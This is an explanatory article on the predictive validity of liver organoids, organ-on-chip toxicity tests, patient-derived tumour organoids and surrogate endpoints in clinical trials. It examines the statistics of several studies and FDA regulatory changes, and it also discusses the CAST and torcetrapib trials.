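To grow a liver organoid, researchers start with pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into any tissue of the body. They take these from an early embryo or make them by reprogramming an adult's skin or blood cells. They then add a series of signalling chemicals that mimics those in an embryo. The cells first become the tissue layer that forms the gut and liver, and then early liver cells. In a protein gel, these divide, stick together and arrange themselves into balls, usually less than a millimetre wide. Further signals make them behave more like adult liver cells. The process takes about a month. Researchers can also grow organoids from a patient's tissue, including tumours.

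Cells in an organoid touch other cells on all sides, whereas cells in a flat dish touch only those beside them. Liver cells in an organoid can regain the two surfaces they have in the body, one facing the blood and the other releasing bile. Because stem cells keep dividing, a laboratory can make thousands of organoids from one person's cells. A spheroid is a simpler ball of cells, and those used in liver testing are usually made of adult cells that have clumped together.

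Chips often use adult cells too. The best-known liver model is the Liver-Chip, made by the Boston company Emulate. Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*. It is a piece of clear, flexible polymer with two channels, one above the other, separated by a porous membrane. Technicians coat the channels with proteins that help cells stick, fill the upper one with hepatocytes (the liver's main working cells) and cover them with gel. In the lower channel they put cells that line the liver's blood vessels, along with stellate cells (which can produce scar tissue) and Kupffer cells (the liver's resident immune cells). A machine then pushes nutrient liquid through both channels, and two days later the technicians add the drug.

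The flow brings oxygen and lets researchers sample the same tissue repeatedly. They measure albumin, a protein that healthy liver cells make, and ALT, an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells and which doctors also measure in patients' blood. *Comparative Analysis of Species-Specific Hepatocyte Function and Drug Effects* (Negi, Sakolish and colleagues, 2025) compared another company's liver chip with flat cultures of cells from the same donors. On the fourth day, human cells were producing about three times as much albumin in the chip as in the flat cultures.

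### What the missing parts hide

Organoids made from stem cells resemble fetal tissue more than adult tissue. Their drug-processing enzymes are usually less active than an adult's. Some drugs, including paracetamol, damage the liver only after these enzymes convert them into something more reactive, so such drugs can look safe when tested on an immature organoid. Immature organoids are also poor models of diseases of old age.

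Most organoids have no blood vessels, so oxygen has to soak in from outside and the middle of a large organoid dies. An organoid without vessels also can't be used to test whether a drug causes clots, makes vessels leak or gets from the blood into the tissue. Getting into the tissue is a common obstacle for brain drugs. The lower channel of the Liver-Chip has a vessel lining but carries no blood.

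Liver models without immune cells can miss some of the most feared liver injuries, which strike a few patients unpredictably. These injuries often occur because the immune system attacks liver cells that the drug has altered. Jonny Sexton of the University of Michigan told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that the Emulate study left out drugs that cause such injuries, including the tuberculosis medicine isoniazid. Adding some immune cells can help. LY3509754, an experimental psoriasis drug, caused acute hepatitis in a Phase I trial. When Li and colleagues added Kupffer and stellate cells to their spheroids, the drug was toxic at about a third of the concentration needed with hepatocytes alone. These spheroids still lack the T cells and antibodies behind many allergic reactions.

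Tissue without nerves can't show that a drug causes pain or nausea, slows the gut or makes blood pressure drop when a patient stands up. Brain organoids contain nerve cells, but they have no behaviour or mood to observe.

A model of a single organ also misses effects that depend on another organ. In an experiment described in the review *Organoids-on-a-chip*, Yin and colleagues gave the antidepressant clomipramine to small balls of human heart cells. The cells beat more weakly, and fewer survived, when they shared a chip with liver organoids than when they were alone. The liver tissue had converted the drug into other substances, which apparently harmed the heart cells.

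Cultures also don't last long. In Negi's chips, human cells covered 82% of the area of their tiny channels on day 4 but only 57% on day 14, and albumin had fallen to about a third of its peak by day 8. Ewart and colleagues exposed their chips to each drug for about a week, whereas some drugs take months to injure a patient's liver. Researchers compensate by raising the concentration, sometimes to hundreds of times what patients have in their blood. This assumes that a large dose for a week has the same effect as a small dose for months. Some slow toxins can be detected without a large dose. Fialuridine, for example, reduced albumin in the Liver-Chip at about the concentration found in patients' blood, but a slow immune reaction might not appear at any dose.

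Results also vary between batches, donors and laboratories, which can hide modest effects. Albumin output from rat cells in Negi's chips varied by 40–80% between experiments, and a laboratory could run only 72 samples at once. Some variation reflects real differences between people. Ewart and colleagues found that the drugs simvastatin and ximelagatran were toxic to cells from one donor but not another. *AI-enhanced clinical trial-in-a-dish platform for improved DILI risk classification* reports that troglitazone, a diabetes drug withdrawn for liver damage, killed cells in spheroids made using blood serum from two of four people. Tests on two or three donors will usually miss a harm that affects one patient in 1,000.

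### The 27-drug study

Most claims that chips can replace animals in liver testing cite the study by Ewart and colleagues, which used 870 chips and reported a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 100%. Most of the team worked for Emulate. The others included scientists at two drug companies and Jack Scannell. The team used Scannell's theory of predictive validity to estimate that the chip could be worth $3 billion a year to the industry. The staff who dosed the chips and analysed the results did not know which drug was which.

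An industry consortium had published a list of drugs for testing liver models, which limited the team's freedom to pick easy ones. The list included seven pairs of chemically similar drugs, one known to harm the liver and the other less harmful or harmless. The chip correctly ranked the two drugs in every pair. The team tested five more drugs based on the list, leaving out one because its toxicity involves the immune system and replacing another that it couldn't buy. It then added eight drugs that had harmed patients' livers and whose toxicity spheroids were known to predict poorly.

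To classify a drug, the team divided the lowest concentration that damaged the chip by the peak concentration in patients' blood. They counted the drug as toxic if this ratio was below 50, a threshold taken from earlier work on spheroids. They then adjusted for the share of each drug that binds to proteins and so can't act on cells, and chose a new threshold of 375 "to maximize sensitivity while avoiding false positives".

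| Analysis | Toxic drugs detected | Non-toxic drugs cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 50, two donors | 12 of 15 | 3 of 3 |
| Adjusted, threshold of 375, two donors | 13 of 15 | 3 of 3 |
| Adjusted, threshold of 375, first donor only | 17 of 22 | 5 of 5 |

The 87% sensitivity is 13 out of 15, with a 95% confidence interval of 61.5% to 96.0%. It comes from the 18 drugs tested on cells from two donors. For all 27 drugs, tested on one donor's cells, sensitivity was 77%.

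The specificity is much less certain. With three correct results out of three, an exact 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 100%, and with five out of five it runs from 48% to 100%. Even these intervals are too favorable, because the team chose the threshold of 375 so that none of these drugs would be a false positive. The chip also produced no false positives at the earlier threshold of 50, which is somewhat reassuring. The chip would have to correctly classify about 35 non-toxic drugs, with no errors, to raise the lower limit above 90%.

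Specificity matters because most candidates in a screen may be harmless to the liver. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 candidates are toxic and the chip detects 87 of them. With a specificity of 90%, it would also reject 90 harmless drugs, so about half of its warnings would be right. With a specificity of 48%, only 16% of its warnings would be right. Ewart and colleagues write that a drug that tests toxic in the chip has about an 87% probability of being toxic in people, but this confuses sensitivity with positive predictive value.

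The choice of drugs also makes it hard to compare the chip with older methods. All the toxic drugs had reached patients after animal testing, so the study shows that the chip can catch drugs that animal tests let through, but not whether it would catch the ones they stop. GEN's *Soon…the First Organ-on-a-Chip Qualified Drug Development Tool*, an article paid for by Emulate, nevertheless calls the chip seven to eight times more accurate than animal models. The comparison with spheroids, which had a sensitivity of 47%, is also unfair because the team had added eight drugs that spheroids predict poorly.

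### Newer and larger tests

Nobody seems to have published an independent repeat of the 27-drug study. In September 2026, Emulate sent data to the FDA that the company says show reproducible results in three independent laboratories, according to Medical Design & Development's *Emulate Advances Human Liver-Chip as Drug Development Tool*. Emulate's chief scientist, Ewart (2026), shows in the slides *Evolution of Organ-on-a-Chip Technology* that an outside laboratory got broadly similar results for the antipsychotic clozapine, but acknowledges that drug companies want better reproducibility and throughput before they use chips routinely.

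In a larger test, Shinozawa and colleagues used liver organoids to screen 238 marketed drugs and found a sensitivity of 88.7% and a specificity of 88.9%, according to the review *Integrated multi-omics, spatial profiling and organoid modeling drive transformative advances*. This specificity is probably a more realistic guide than 100%. If one candidate in ten were toxic, about 47% of positive results would be correct.

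Li and colleagues moved their spheroid method to new laboratories and tested it on drugs that had recently caused problems in trials. Repeat experiments with five known liver toxins agreed almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.98). Tolebrutinib, a multiple sclerosis drug that the FDA rejected over liver injuries, was toxic to the spheroids at six times its concentration in patients' blood. Danuglipron, a weight-loss pill whose maker abandoned it, was toxic at 15 times that concentration, while orforglipron, a similar pill that had shown no liver problems in trials, was toxic only above 30 times. Azelaprag and tirzepatide seemed safe separately but were toxic together, as a trial had found.

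These are encouraging results on drugs that nobody had used to develop the method. But the researchers already knew the trial outcomes, they tested very few safe drugs, and some of the researchers work for companies that specialise in liver spheroids. Publishing predictions before the trial outcomes are known would be a stronger test.

### Why human cells can still mislead

Negi and colleagues tested chips containing dog, rat and monkey cells as well as human ones. Fialuridine, which had looked safe for the liver in animal tests, reduced albumin in the dog cells almost as much as in the human cells. The concentration was 100 times that in patients' blood, so a high enough dose might also have harmed live dogs. Still, the dog chip showed a sign of toxicity that the animal studies had not, so using cells from the right species doesn't guarantee that a chip will match the whole animal.

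The fast-growing cell lines that misled cancer researchers were also human. Emulate's *Predictive Validity*, a company article about Scannell's work, explains that he calls the range of cases in which a model predicts well its "domain of validity". A cell line can have human genes and still have a narrow domain of validity.

Even with the right cells, researchers have to work out which concentration in the chip corresponds to a dose in a patient. The polymer in the Liver-Chip absorbs some drugs, so the cells may get less than intended. Adjusting for protein binding and changing the threshold raised the correlation between the chip's results and the severity of liver injury in patients from 0.43 to 0.78. The adjustment makes biological sense, but such a large increase shows that the chip's apparent validity depends heavily on the analysis.

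Toxicity in a single organ is the easiest outcome for an organoid or organ-on-chip to predict. Tests can reasonably start with healthy cells, such as liver cells, many kinds of damage lead to the same loss of function, and harm to one organ can be enough to stop a drug's development. To predict efficacy, a model must reproduce the disease, including whatever sustains it in patients. For the drug to work in patients, it must also reach the tissue and change the disease for long enough to improve how they feel or function, without doing too much harm elsewhere. Even a chip that perfectly reproduced the death of motor neurons couldn't show whether a drug would let an ALS patient walk for longer.

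Drug efficacy is easier to test in organoids for some diseases than for others. In cystic fibrosis, a faulty channel in the cell surface stops salt and water from moving normally. Gut organoids grown from patients' cells swell when a drug restores the channel, so researchers can see the main defect and its repair in a dish. Few common diseases have such a simple cause that is also visible in one type of cell.

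### What US regulators have changed

In December 2022, Congress passed the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which replaced wording in US drug law that called for animal tests before human trials with "nonclinical tests", which can include cell-based tests and computer models. The act did not ban animal tests or require the FDA to accept any particular alternative.

The FDA's April 2025 roadmap set out a stepwise plan to replace animal safety tests with validated alternatives, which the agency calls new approach methodologies. A typical antibody programme uses 144 monkeys, at up to $50,000 each, according to roadmap figures cited in Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). In December 2025, the agency issued draft guidance on reducing monkey tests for some antibodies.

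Draft guidance from the FDA in March 2026 describes what a developer should show for a new method:

- its context of use, meaning the exact regulatory question it will answer
- its relevance to human biology, including how it can detect the toxicity in question
- its technical reliability, with results that others can reproduce
- its fitness for purpose, meaning that the results would help a regulator decide.

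On 21 September 2026, the FDA issued a direct final rule that would replace terms such as "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations. The rule would not change the standard of evidence. According to Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop "Animal" from Its Rules. Let's Lock It In* (2026), comments are open until 7 December and the rule can take effect on 4 February 2027 at the earliest. If the FDA receives significant adverse comments, it will withdraw the rule and start the ordinary, slower process. Both chambers of Congress have passed versions of the FDA Modernization Act 3.0, which would force the agency to make the change, but they have not agreed on one text.

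Developers can already submit data from a chip and argue that it suits their drug. Formal qualification would spare them from repeating that argument each time. The FDA completed the first of three steps in September 2024, when it accepted Emulate's letter of intent. The company filed its full package two years later, and the FDA has yet to decide. Under the proposal, developers would use the chip only to assess whether a candidate is more or less likely to injure the liver than a related drug whose risk is already known. This use matches the study's strongest result, the seven pairs.

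### How fast to replace animals

Rise for Animals, which campaigns against animal experiments, argues that regulators apply a double standard by requiring new methods to pass a validation that animal tests never had to pass. The group is right that animal tests never faced this requirement, and a clean animal result is only modest evidence that a drug will be safe in people. While new methods await validation, drugs that a human liver model could have identified as harmful continue to injure people in trials. Companies also have little reason to collect the evidence that would validate chips if they expect regulators to ignore chip data.

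The case for caution is that an animal test examines every organ at once, including those nobody expected the drug to harm, while a liver chip can't detect damage to the kidneys or the developing fetus. A regulator who dropped the animal study because a liver chip showed no toxicity would lose that broad check, however weak it is. A chip with poor specificity would also stop good drugs before they reached patients.

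The double standard is a good reason to test animal methods as strictly as new ones, but five non-toxic drugs are still too few to validate a chip. Replacement can go fastest where the question is narrow and the animal adds little. For example, the FDA already supports replacing the rabbit test for fever-causing contaminants with laboratory assays. For general toxicity, adding chips to animal tests is easier to justify today than removing the animals.

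Companies could make the later decision much easier by testing every drug about to enter Phase I on chips and sealing the results until the trial ends. Because the results would not influence which drugs went ahead, the data would include drugs that the chips wrongly flagged as toxic. A few hundred drugs tested this way would give a far better estimate of specificity than the five in Emulate's study.

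## Tumour organoids as predictors of one patient's response

Cancer doctors use organoids to predict whether a drug will work for a particular patient. Drug developers use them earlier, when they don't yet know whether a drug works in anyone. A patient with bowel cancer usually gets a drug that has already shrunk some people's tumours, but it may not shrink hers. Researchers can grow organoids from her tumour, add the drug and see whether the cells die.

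The validity of this test is much easier to measure than that of a test for new drugs. Many patients get standard chemotherapy whatever their organoids show, so researchers also learn what happens to those whose organoids resisted the drug. In contrast, compounds that fail in animals are rarely tested in people. Successes are also more common, because a standard cancer drug might work in 20% or 60% of patients, while good candidates in a discovery programme are rare.

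Tumour models can match a drug's average response rate and still be useless for predicting one patient's response. Newsroom America's *NIH Patient-Derived Cancer Models Mirror Human Trial Drug Response Rates* (2026) describes 71 tumours that researchers at the US National Institutes of Health grew in animals from fragments of patients' tumours. Overall, these tumours responded to seven treatments about as often as patients had in Phase II trials. This is good evidence that such models can estimate how often a drug will work. But even if 30% of the models and 30% of the patients respond, the models that respond may not be the ones grown from the patients who respond.

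### From biopsy to test result

A doctor takes a piece of the tumour with a needle or during surgery. Technicians grow its cells into organoids and check that these match the tumour, since healthy cells from the sample can outgrow the cancer. They divide the organoids among small wells and add the drug at a range of concentrations. *Patient-derived organoids as a predictive biomarker for treatment response in cancer patients* (Wensink, Elias and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 17 studies, in which exposure lasted from 2 to 24 days. Most laboratories then add a chemical that makes living cells glow, and use the brightness of each well to plot how cell survival falls as the dose rises.

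To turn that curve into advice, the laboratory needs a cut-off between "sensitive" and "resistant", but there is no standard one. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Patient‐derived tumor organoids exhibit high predictive accuracy and clinical promise across cancers*, found that some laboratories split their patients at the median, some required a fixed percentage of cells to die, and some picked the value that best separated patients who had responded from those who hadn't.

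Growing the organoids typically takes two to four weeks, according to Yue, Carchidi and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Translation of Patient‐Derived Organoids*, and testing takes additional time. Bladder cancer results can be ready 10 days after the biopsy, but in pancreatic cancer the median wait for the first drug data has exceeded 48 days. Tan, Mouradov and colleagues (2023), in *Unified framework for patient-derived, tumor-organoid-based predictive testing*, judged seven weeks feasible for bowel cancer. Assessing the organoids too early can make predictions less accurate. In *Comprehensive dissection of rectal cancer organoids in responses to chemoradiation*, predictions kept improving from day 3 to day 24 after treatment, because some organoids that had looked healthy in the first week later died, while others recovered.

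Many samples never produce a result. For *Patient-derived organoids predict treatment response in metastatic colorectal cancer* (2025), Smabers, Wensink and colleagues enrolled 232 patients, obtained 205 biopsies and grew organoids from 52% of them. Their success rate rose from 22% to 75% as they gained experience and improved the culture conditions.

### Twenty-one comparisons

*Patient-derived organoids model treatment response of metastatic gastrointestinal cancers* (Vlachogiannis, Hedayat and colleagues, 2018) started this field. The team collected 110 biopsies from 71 patients in four early trials and grew organoids from 70% of the samples that contained enough cancer cells. In 21 comparisons between organoids and patients, the organoids were sensitive in all 7 cases where the patient had responded (100% sensitivity) and resistant in 13 of the 14 where the patient had not (93% specificity).

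The 95% confidence intervals run from 59% to 100% for sensitivity and from 66% to nearly 100% for specificity. Even these intervals are probably too narrow because, according to Wensink and colleagues, the 21 comparisons came from only 15 patients.

Some of the individual cases are more persuasive than the totals. In one patient taking the drug TAS-102, one of two liver tumours stayed stable while the other grew quickly. Organoids from the growing tumour needed about eight times as much of the drug to slow their growth by half as organoids from the stable one. In another patient, genetic markers suggested that the tumour should respond to cetuximab, but neither the tumour nor its organoids did. However, the team grew these organoids after the patient's cancer had started growing again on cetuximab, so the organoids matched a result that doctors already knew.

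People make three claims for tumour organoids. The most modest is that their responses correlate with patients' responses, which a laboratory can show after the patients have been treated. A stronger claim is that organoids predict a patient's response before treatment. Testing this requires a biopsy taken beforehand and a cut-off fixed in advance. The third claim, which matters most to patients, is that they will live longer if doctors use organoids to choose their drugs. Only a trial that compares this approach with ordinary treatment can show that. The 2018 study mostly supports the claim about correlation.

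### Accuracy in larger studies

The higher accuracy in the later of two pooled analyses may not reflect a real improvement. Wensink and colleagues found a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 74%, and Li and colleagues, who later pooled 31 studies, found 91% and 79%. The median study in the later review had 13 patients, and the individual results below, most of them from that review, suggest that near-perfect scores occur mainly in small studies.

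| Cancer and treatment | Comparisons | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, chemotherapy | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Pancreas, mainly chemotherapy | 11 | 100% | 100% |
| Bowel and stomach, various drugs (Vlachogiannis) | 21 | 100% | 93% |
| Bowel, standard chemotherapy (Tan) | 39 | 67% | 96% |
| Lung, chemotherapy or targeted drugs | 54 | 81% | 86% |
| Bowel, chemotherapy | 64 | 63% | 94% |
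| Rectum, chemotherapy with radiation | 80 | 92% | 79% |
| Bowel, the FOLFOX combination | 148 | 75% | 75% |

The largest of these studies also chose its cut-off using the same patients whose responses it was predicting, so 75% may be too high. *Use of patient-derived tumor organoid platform* has the same problem. In that study of 86 people with rectal cancer, the disease returned or spread in 23 of the 32 with resistant organoids and only 4 of the 54 with sensitive ones. That gap may also be inflated, because the researchers picked the cut-off that best separated the two groups.

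Some published accuracy figures mean very little. In one lung cancer study, all 51 comparisons involved organoids that had tested sensitive, and 45 of the patients responded. The test therefore scored 100% for sensitivity and 88% for accuracy, even though it gave every patient the same result. A similar problem arises whenever doctors give only the drugs that appeared to work on the organoids, because nobody learns how patients would have done on the rejected drugs. Unpublished data are also a problem. Sakshaug, Folkesson and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review*, found usable accuracy data in seven studies of bowel cancer. Four more studies probably had such data, but their authors didn't reply when asked for them.

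The study by Smabers and colleagues is better evidence for prediction because the team took biopsies before treatment began. In an interim analysis of 42 organoids, sensitivity to the drugs correlated with the change in the size of patients' tumours, with coefficients of 0.54 to 0.60. For the combination of 5-fluorouracil and oxaliplatin, the basis of FOLFOX, 78% of the "sensitive" results and 80% of the "resistant" ones were right. An earlier Dutch study found that organoids predicted responses to irinotecan but not to this combination, which only ten of its patients received. The difference could be due to chance or to how the laboratories ran the test.

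### Drugs that act outside the cancer cell

Most tumour organoids contain only cancer cells, so they are suited to testing drugs that kill cancer cells directly. The body has to activate some of these drugs before they work. To test irinotecan, for example, laboratories add SN-38, the substance the body makes from it.

Drugs that act on blood vessels are harder to test in organoids, which have none. Vlachogiannis and colleagues found that regorafenib had no effect on their organoids, although it helped some of the patients, apparently by cutting off their tumours' blood supply. The team then implanted organoids in the livers of mice, which supplied the vessels. The drug thinned the vessels in tumours grown from a patient who had responded for ten months, but not in those from a patient who had never responded. This shows that the missing vessels mattered, but the method requires animals and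 would be too slow for many patients.

Immunotherapy has the same difficulty. Checkpoint inhibitors release a brake on immune cells, which then attack the tumour, so the drugs have nothing to act on in an organoid made only of cancer cells. In one bowel cancer study that Wensink and colleagues reviewed, researchers grew organoids alongside the patients' own T cells and measured whether the T cells became active. The test identified half of the tumours that responded and gave no false positives, but the study included only 12 organoids.

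A newer method keeps the tumour's own immune cells alive on a chip with flowing fluid. In a 2026 liver cancer study included by Li and colleagues, researchers used it to test camrelizumab, a checkpoint inhibitor, with apatinib, which blocks the growth of blood vessels. The test identified all 7 patients who did well and 12 of the 17 who did badly. So including immune cells can make these drugs testable, but the studies are about as small as the first organoid studies. Immune cells also tend to die sooner in culture than cancer cells, and a chip can't show whether new immune cells would arrive from the rest of the body.

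### When a result should change treatment

The larger studies support a sensitivity and specificity of roughly 80% for these tests. A test's value to a patient also depends on how often the drug works in her type of cancer.

| Per 100 patients | Drug works in 20% | Drug works in 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Test sensitive and respond | 16 | 48 |
| Test sensitive but don't respond | 16 | 8 |
| Test resistant but would respond | 4 | 12 |
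| Test resistant and wouldn't respond | 64 | 32 |
| Chance of response after a sensitive result | 50% | 86% |
| Chance of response after a resistant result | 6% | 27% |

A resistant result should change treatment only if there is a better alternative. In the cancer where the drug works in 60% of patients, a patient with resistant organoids still has a 27% chance of responding. If the alternative works in 20% of patients, she should take the original drug anyway, so the test has not changed her treatment. If the alternative works in 40%, she should switch, assuming the side effects are similar.

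In the cancer where the drug works in 20% of patients, a resistant result lowers the chance of a response to 6%. It would make sense to switch to an alternative that works in 15% of patients, or to stop treatment if the drug is very toxic. Switching everyone with a resistant result would raise the number of responders per 100 patients from 20 to about 26. This assumes that the alternative works equally well in tumours that resist the first drug, which is optimistic. If half the biopsies failed to produce organoids, the gain would fall from six patients to three, and in a fast-growing cancer, waiting weeks for the result could cancel that gain.

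Testing many drugs at once can also produce more false "sensitive" results than true ones. Suppose a laboratory tests ten drugs, each of which works in 5% of patients. Each patient would get, on average, about two false "sensitive" results and 0.4 true ones, so a drug with a "sensitive" result would have only a 17% chance of working.

### Trials of organoid-guided treatment

That arithmetic may help explain the results of SENSOR, a Dutch trial that offered experimental drugs to people with bowel cancer after standard treatment had failed. Three patients took vistusertib and three took capivasertib because their organoids had responded to these drugs. *The Efficacy of Using Patient-Derived Organoids to Predict Treatment Response* reports that the cancer progressed in all six, after a brief stable period in one (Li and colleagues count two patients with a stable period). New biopsies just before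 treatment had confirmed that the organoids were still sensitive.

Six failures in a row would happen less than 2% of the time if each patient had a 50% chance of responding, and about a third of the time if each had a 17% chance. Drugs that block the growth pathway targeted in SENSOR have a poor record in bowel cancer, partly because tumours develop resistance and partly because of side effects, and an organoid that dies within days can't show either problem.

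A larger trial, *Precision medicine applied to metastatic colorectal cancer using tumor-derived organoids*, used drugs that had already shown some activity in trials. Of the 90 patients who enrolled, organoid testing identified at least one drug for 44, and 34 started treatment, a median of 52 days after enrolling. The other ten had died or become too ill. Half of the treated patients were alive without progression two months later, which met the trial's goal. Yue and colleagues infer that 18% of enrolled patients probably benefited, but the trial had no control group, and some of these cancers might not have progressed in two months anyway.

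Comparisons with other patients look more impressive but are easy to misread. In a breast cancer study, the median time without progression was 11 months for patients whose doctors used organoids to choose treatment and 5 months for the others. The study does not appear to have been randomised, so the groups may have differed from the start. For instance, patients can receive organoid-guided treatment only if their organoids grow and they stay well enough to wait for the results.

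AVATAR, a randomised Phase III trial in 137 patients with pancreatic cancer, used organoids as one part of a strategy based mainly on sequencing tumour DNA. Yue and colleagues report that patients who received a matched treatment lived longer. Randomisation doesn't remove the bias in this comparison, because patients had to survive long enough to receive the matched treatment. The trial also can't separate the contribution of the organoids from that of the sequencing.

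The closest thing to a positive randomised result for organoids comes from a related test that uses a patient's tumour cells but not organoids. In *ChemoID-guided therapy improves objective response rate in recurrent platinum-resistant ovarian cancer*, doctors chose chemotherapy with or without the test results, and tumours shrank more often when doctors had them. This is evidence that testing a patient's cells can improve the choice of drug, although shrinkage is a surrogate for longer life.

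Li and colleagues found no published results from a large randomised trial of organoids as of June 2026. They counted 97 registered trials, nine of which randomise patients between organoid-guided and conventional treatment. Only one of the 97 was marked as completed. A Phase III breast cancer trial with a target of 302 patients is recruiting, but its main outcome is time without progression, so it may not show whether the patients live longer.

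## Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials

Time without progression, the main outcome of that breast cancer trial, is a surrogate endpoint. Researchers measure a surrogate in the patients who take the drug, so they don't have to extrapolate from mice or cultured cells. They still have to extrapolate from the measurement to the patients' health, and a drug can change one without changing the other.

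A measurement is a valid surrogate endpoint only if a drug's effect on it predicts the drug's effect on how patients feel, function or survive. It is not enough for the measurement to be a marker of risk, meaning that people with worse readings tend to do worse later, or a marker of drug response, meaning that it changes when people take the drug.

### Fewer irregular heartbeats, more deaths

After a heart attack, patients who have frequent extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, and many assumed that suppressing them would prevent deaths.

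The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this assumption. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only the patients whose extra beats could be suppressed. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to encainide, flecainide or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already responded well to treatment, as measured by the marker.

After an average of ten months, 43 patients on the drugs had died of arrhythmia, compared with 16 on placebo. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports 63 deaths from all causes among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). The investigators could not explain the extra deaths. Damaged heart muscle probably causes both the extra beats and the sudden deaths, so removing the beats would not remove the risk of sudden death. The drugs also seem to have made fatal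 rhythms more likely, perhaps when the heart was short of blood.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the year the investigators stopped giving the two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice published a definition of a valid surrogate. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the clinical endpoint. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of people with multiple sclerosis, turns this into four conditions that researchers can check in a trial:

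- the treatment improves the clinical endpoint
- the treatment improves the surrogate
- the surrogate and the clinical endpoint are correlated
- the treatment's effect on the clinical endpoint is no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the surrogate.

The last condition is the demanding one. *Informed decision‐making* gives Prentice's formal version, which in simplified notation is

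*λ*(*t* | *S*, *Z*) = *λ*(*t* | *S*).

Here *λ* is the rate of clinical events at time *t*, *S* is the patient's history on the surrogate and *Z* is the treatment. Once we know how a patient's surrogate has changed, also knowing her treatment should not help us predict her risk. The surrogate must therefore account for the treatment's whole effect, even though most drugs act in more than one way. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard".

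Checking the condition is also difficult. Suppose a drug has a hazard ratio for death of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.98), which becomes 0.85 (0.69 to 1.04) after adjustment for the surrogate. The effect is no longer significant, so the surrogate passes, although about three-quarters of the effect remains unexplained. Surrogates pass this part of the test more easily in small trials, where few effects reach significance. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* cites this lack of statistical power as a main reason researchers began combining several trials.

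Adjusting for the surrogate also undoes some of the benefit of randomisation, because patients in the two groups who end up with the same reading may differ in other ways. Someone whose blood pressure fell on placebo may have lost weight or given up salt, while someone with the same fall on the drug may have made no such changes.

### The surrogate paradox

A drug can increase deaths overall even if it improves a marker and that improvement benefits patients. For example, if 100 of every 1,000 untreated patients die and the drug's effect on the marker multiplies deaths by 0.8, that effect alone would reduce deaths to 80. But if the drug also has an unnoticed effect that multiplies deaths by 1.5, 120 patients would die (100 × 0.8 × 1.5), 20% more than without treatment. Any unnoticed effect that multiplied deaths by more than 1.25 would outweigh the benefit.

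In a trial, for example, such a drug might reduce the share of patients with a high reading from 50% to 30%.

| Group | Patients with a high reading | Deaths among them | Deaths among patients with a low reading | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 50% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Drug | 30% | 22.5% | 7.5% | 12% |

In both groups, patients with a high marker reading are three times as likely to die as those with a low one, and the drug lowers the reading. A researcher who looked only at the patients on the drug would find that those with low readings did much better, and might conclude that the drug was saving them. Only a comparison of the randomised groups shows that the drug is harmful.

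Even a strong correlation between a biomarker and patients' outcomes isn't enough to establish the biomarker as a surrogate endpoint. *Examining amyloid reduction as a surrogate endpoint through latent class analysis* relies on such a correlation. It grouped people with an inherited form of Alzheimer's disease by how the amyloid protein in their brains changed during a trial of two drugs. Those whose amyloid fell declined more slowly than those whose amyloid increased, which the paper presents as support for amyloid as a surrogate. Yet neither drug slowed cognitive decline compared with placebo in the trial. People whose amyloid falls may differ from the others in ways that also affect their memory.

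### Comparing trials instead of patients

A better method treats each randomised trial as a single data point. For each one, analysts calculate how much more the surrogate changed on the drug than on the control, and how much the drug changed the rate of clinical events. They then fit a line through the trials:

ln(hazard ratio) = *a* + *b* × (difference in the surrogate) + error.

The *R*² of this line, the share of the variation between trials that it explains, measures the trial-level association. Both quantities in the equation come from randomised comparisons, so the effects within each trial can't be due to some patients having healthier habits. Hidden harms also become visible, because a drug like the one in the table would lie far from the line.

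*Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* describes two schemes for judging surrogates. Both require a trial-level correlation measure of at least 0.6, but they use different statistics. These cut-offs are conventions. *R*² depends partly on which trials exist. If every drug had changed the surrogate by about the same amount, *R*² would be low even for an excellent surrogate.

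A regulator judging one new drug can use the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest improvement in the surrogate that predicts, with 95% confidence, some benefit on the clinical endpoint. Analysts find it by drawing prediction limits around the regression line that relates treatment effects on the surrogate to those on the clinical endpoint across trials. These limits are wider than the uncertainty about the line itself because individual trials scatter around it. The threshold is the effect on the surrogate at which the less favourable limit crosses a hazard ratio of 1 for the clinical endpoint. If the association is weak or there are few trials, the threshold may be larger than any real drug can achieve.

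### Torcetrapib

Heart attacks are less common in people with high HDL cholesterol and more common in people with high LDL cholesterol. Torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL particles to LDL particles, so it raises HDL cholesterol and lowers LDL cholesterol, which both look like improvements.

*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reported a trial of 15,067 people, all of whom took the statin atorvastatin. After a year, those who also took torcetrapib had 72% more HDL and 25% less LDL than at the start. They also had more heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events than those on atorvastatin alone (hazard ratio 1.25), and more of them died (hazard ratio 1.58). The trial stopped early because of the deaths.

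Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) by 5.4 mm Hg, but this may not explain the drug's harm. ACC's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients with larger rises were less likely to die than those with smaller ones. The drug also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Barter and colleagues found more deaths among patients with larger falls in potassium, which would fit an aldosterone effect, but they looked for this pattern after the trial and could not rule out harm from blocking CETP itself.

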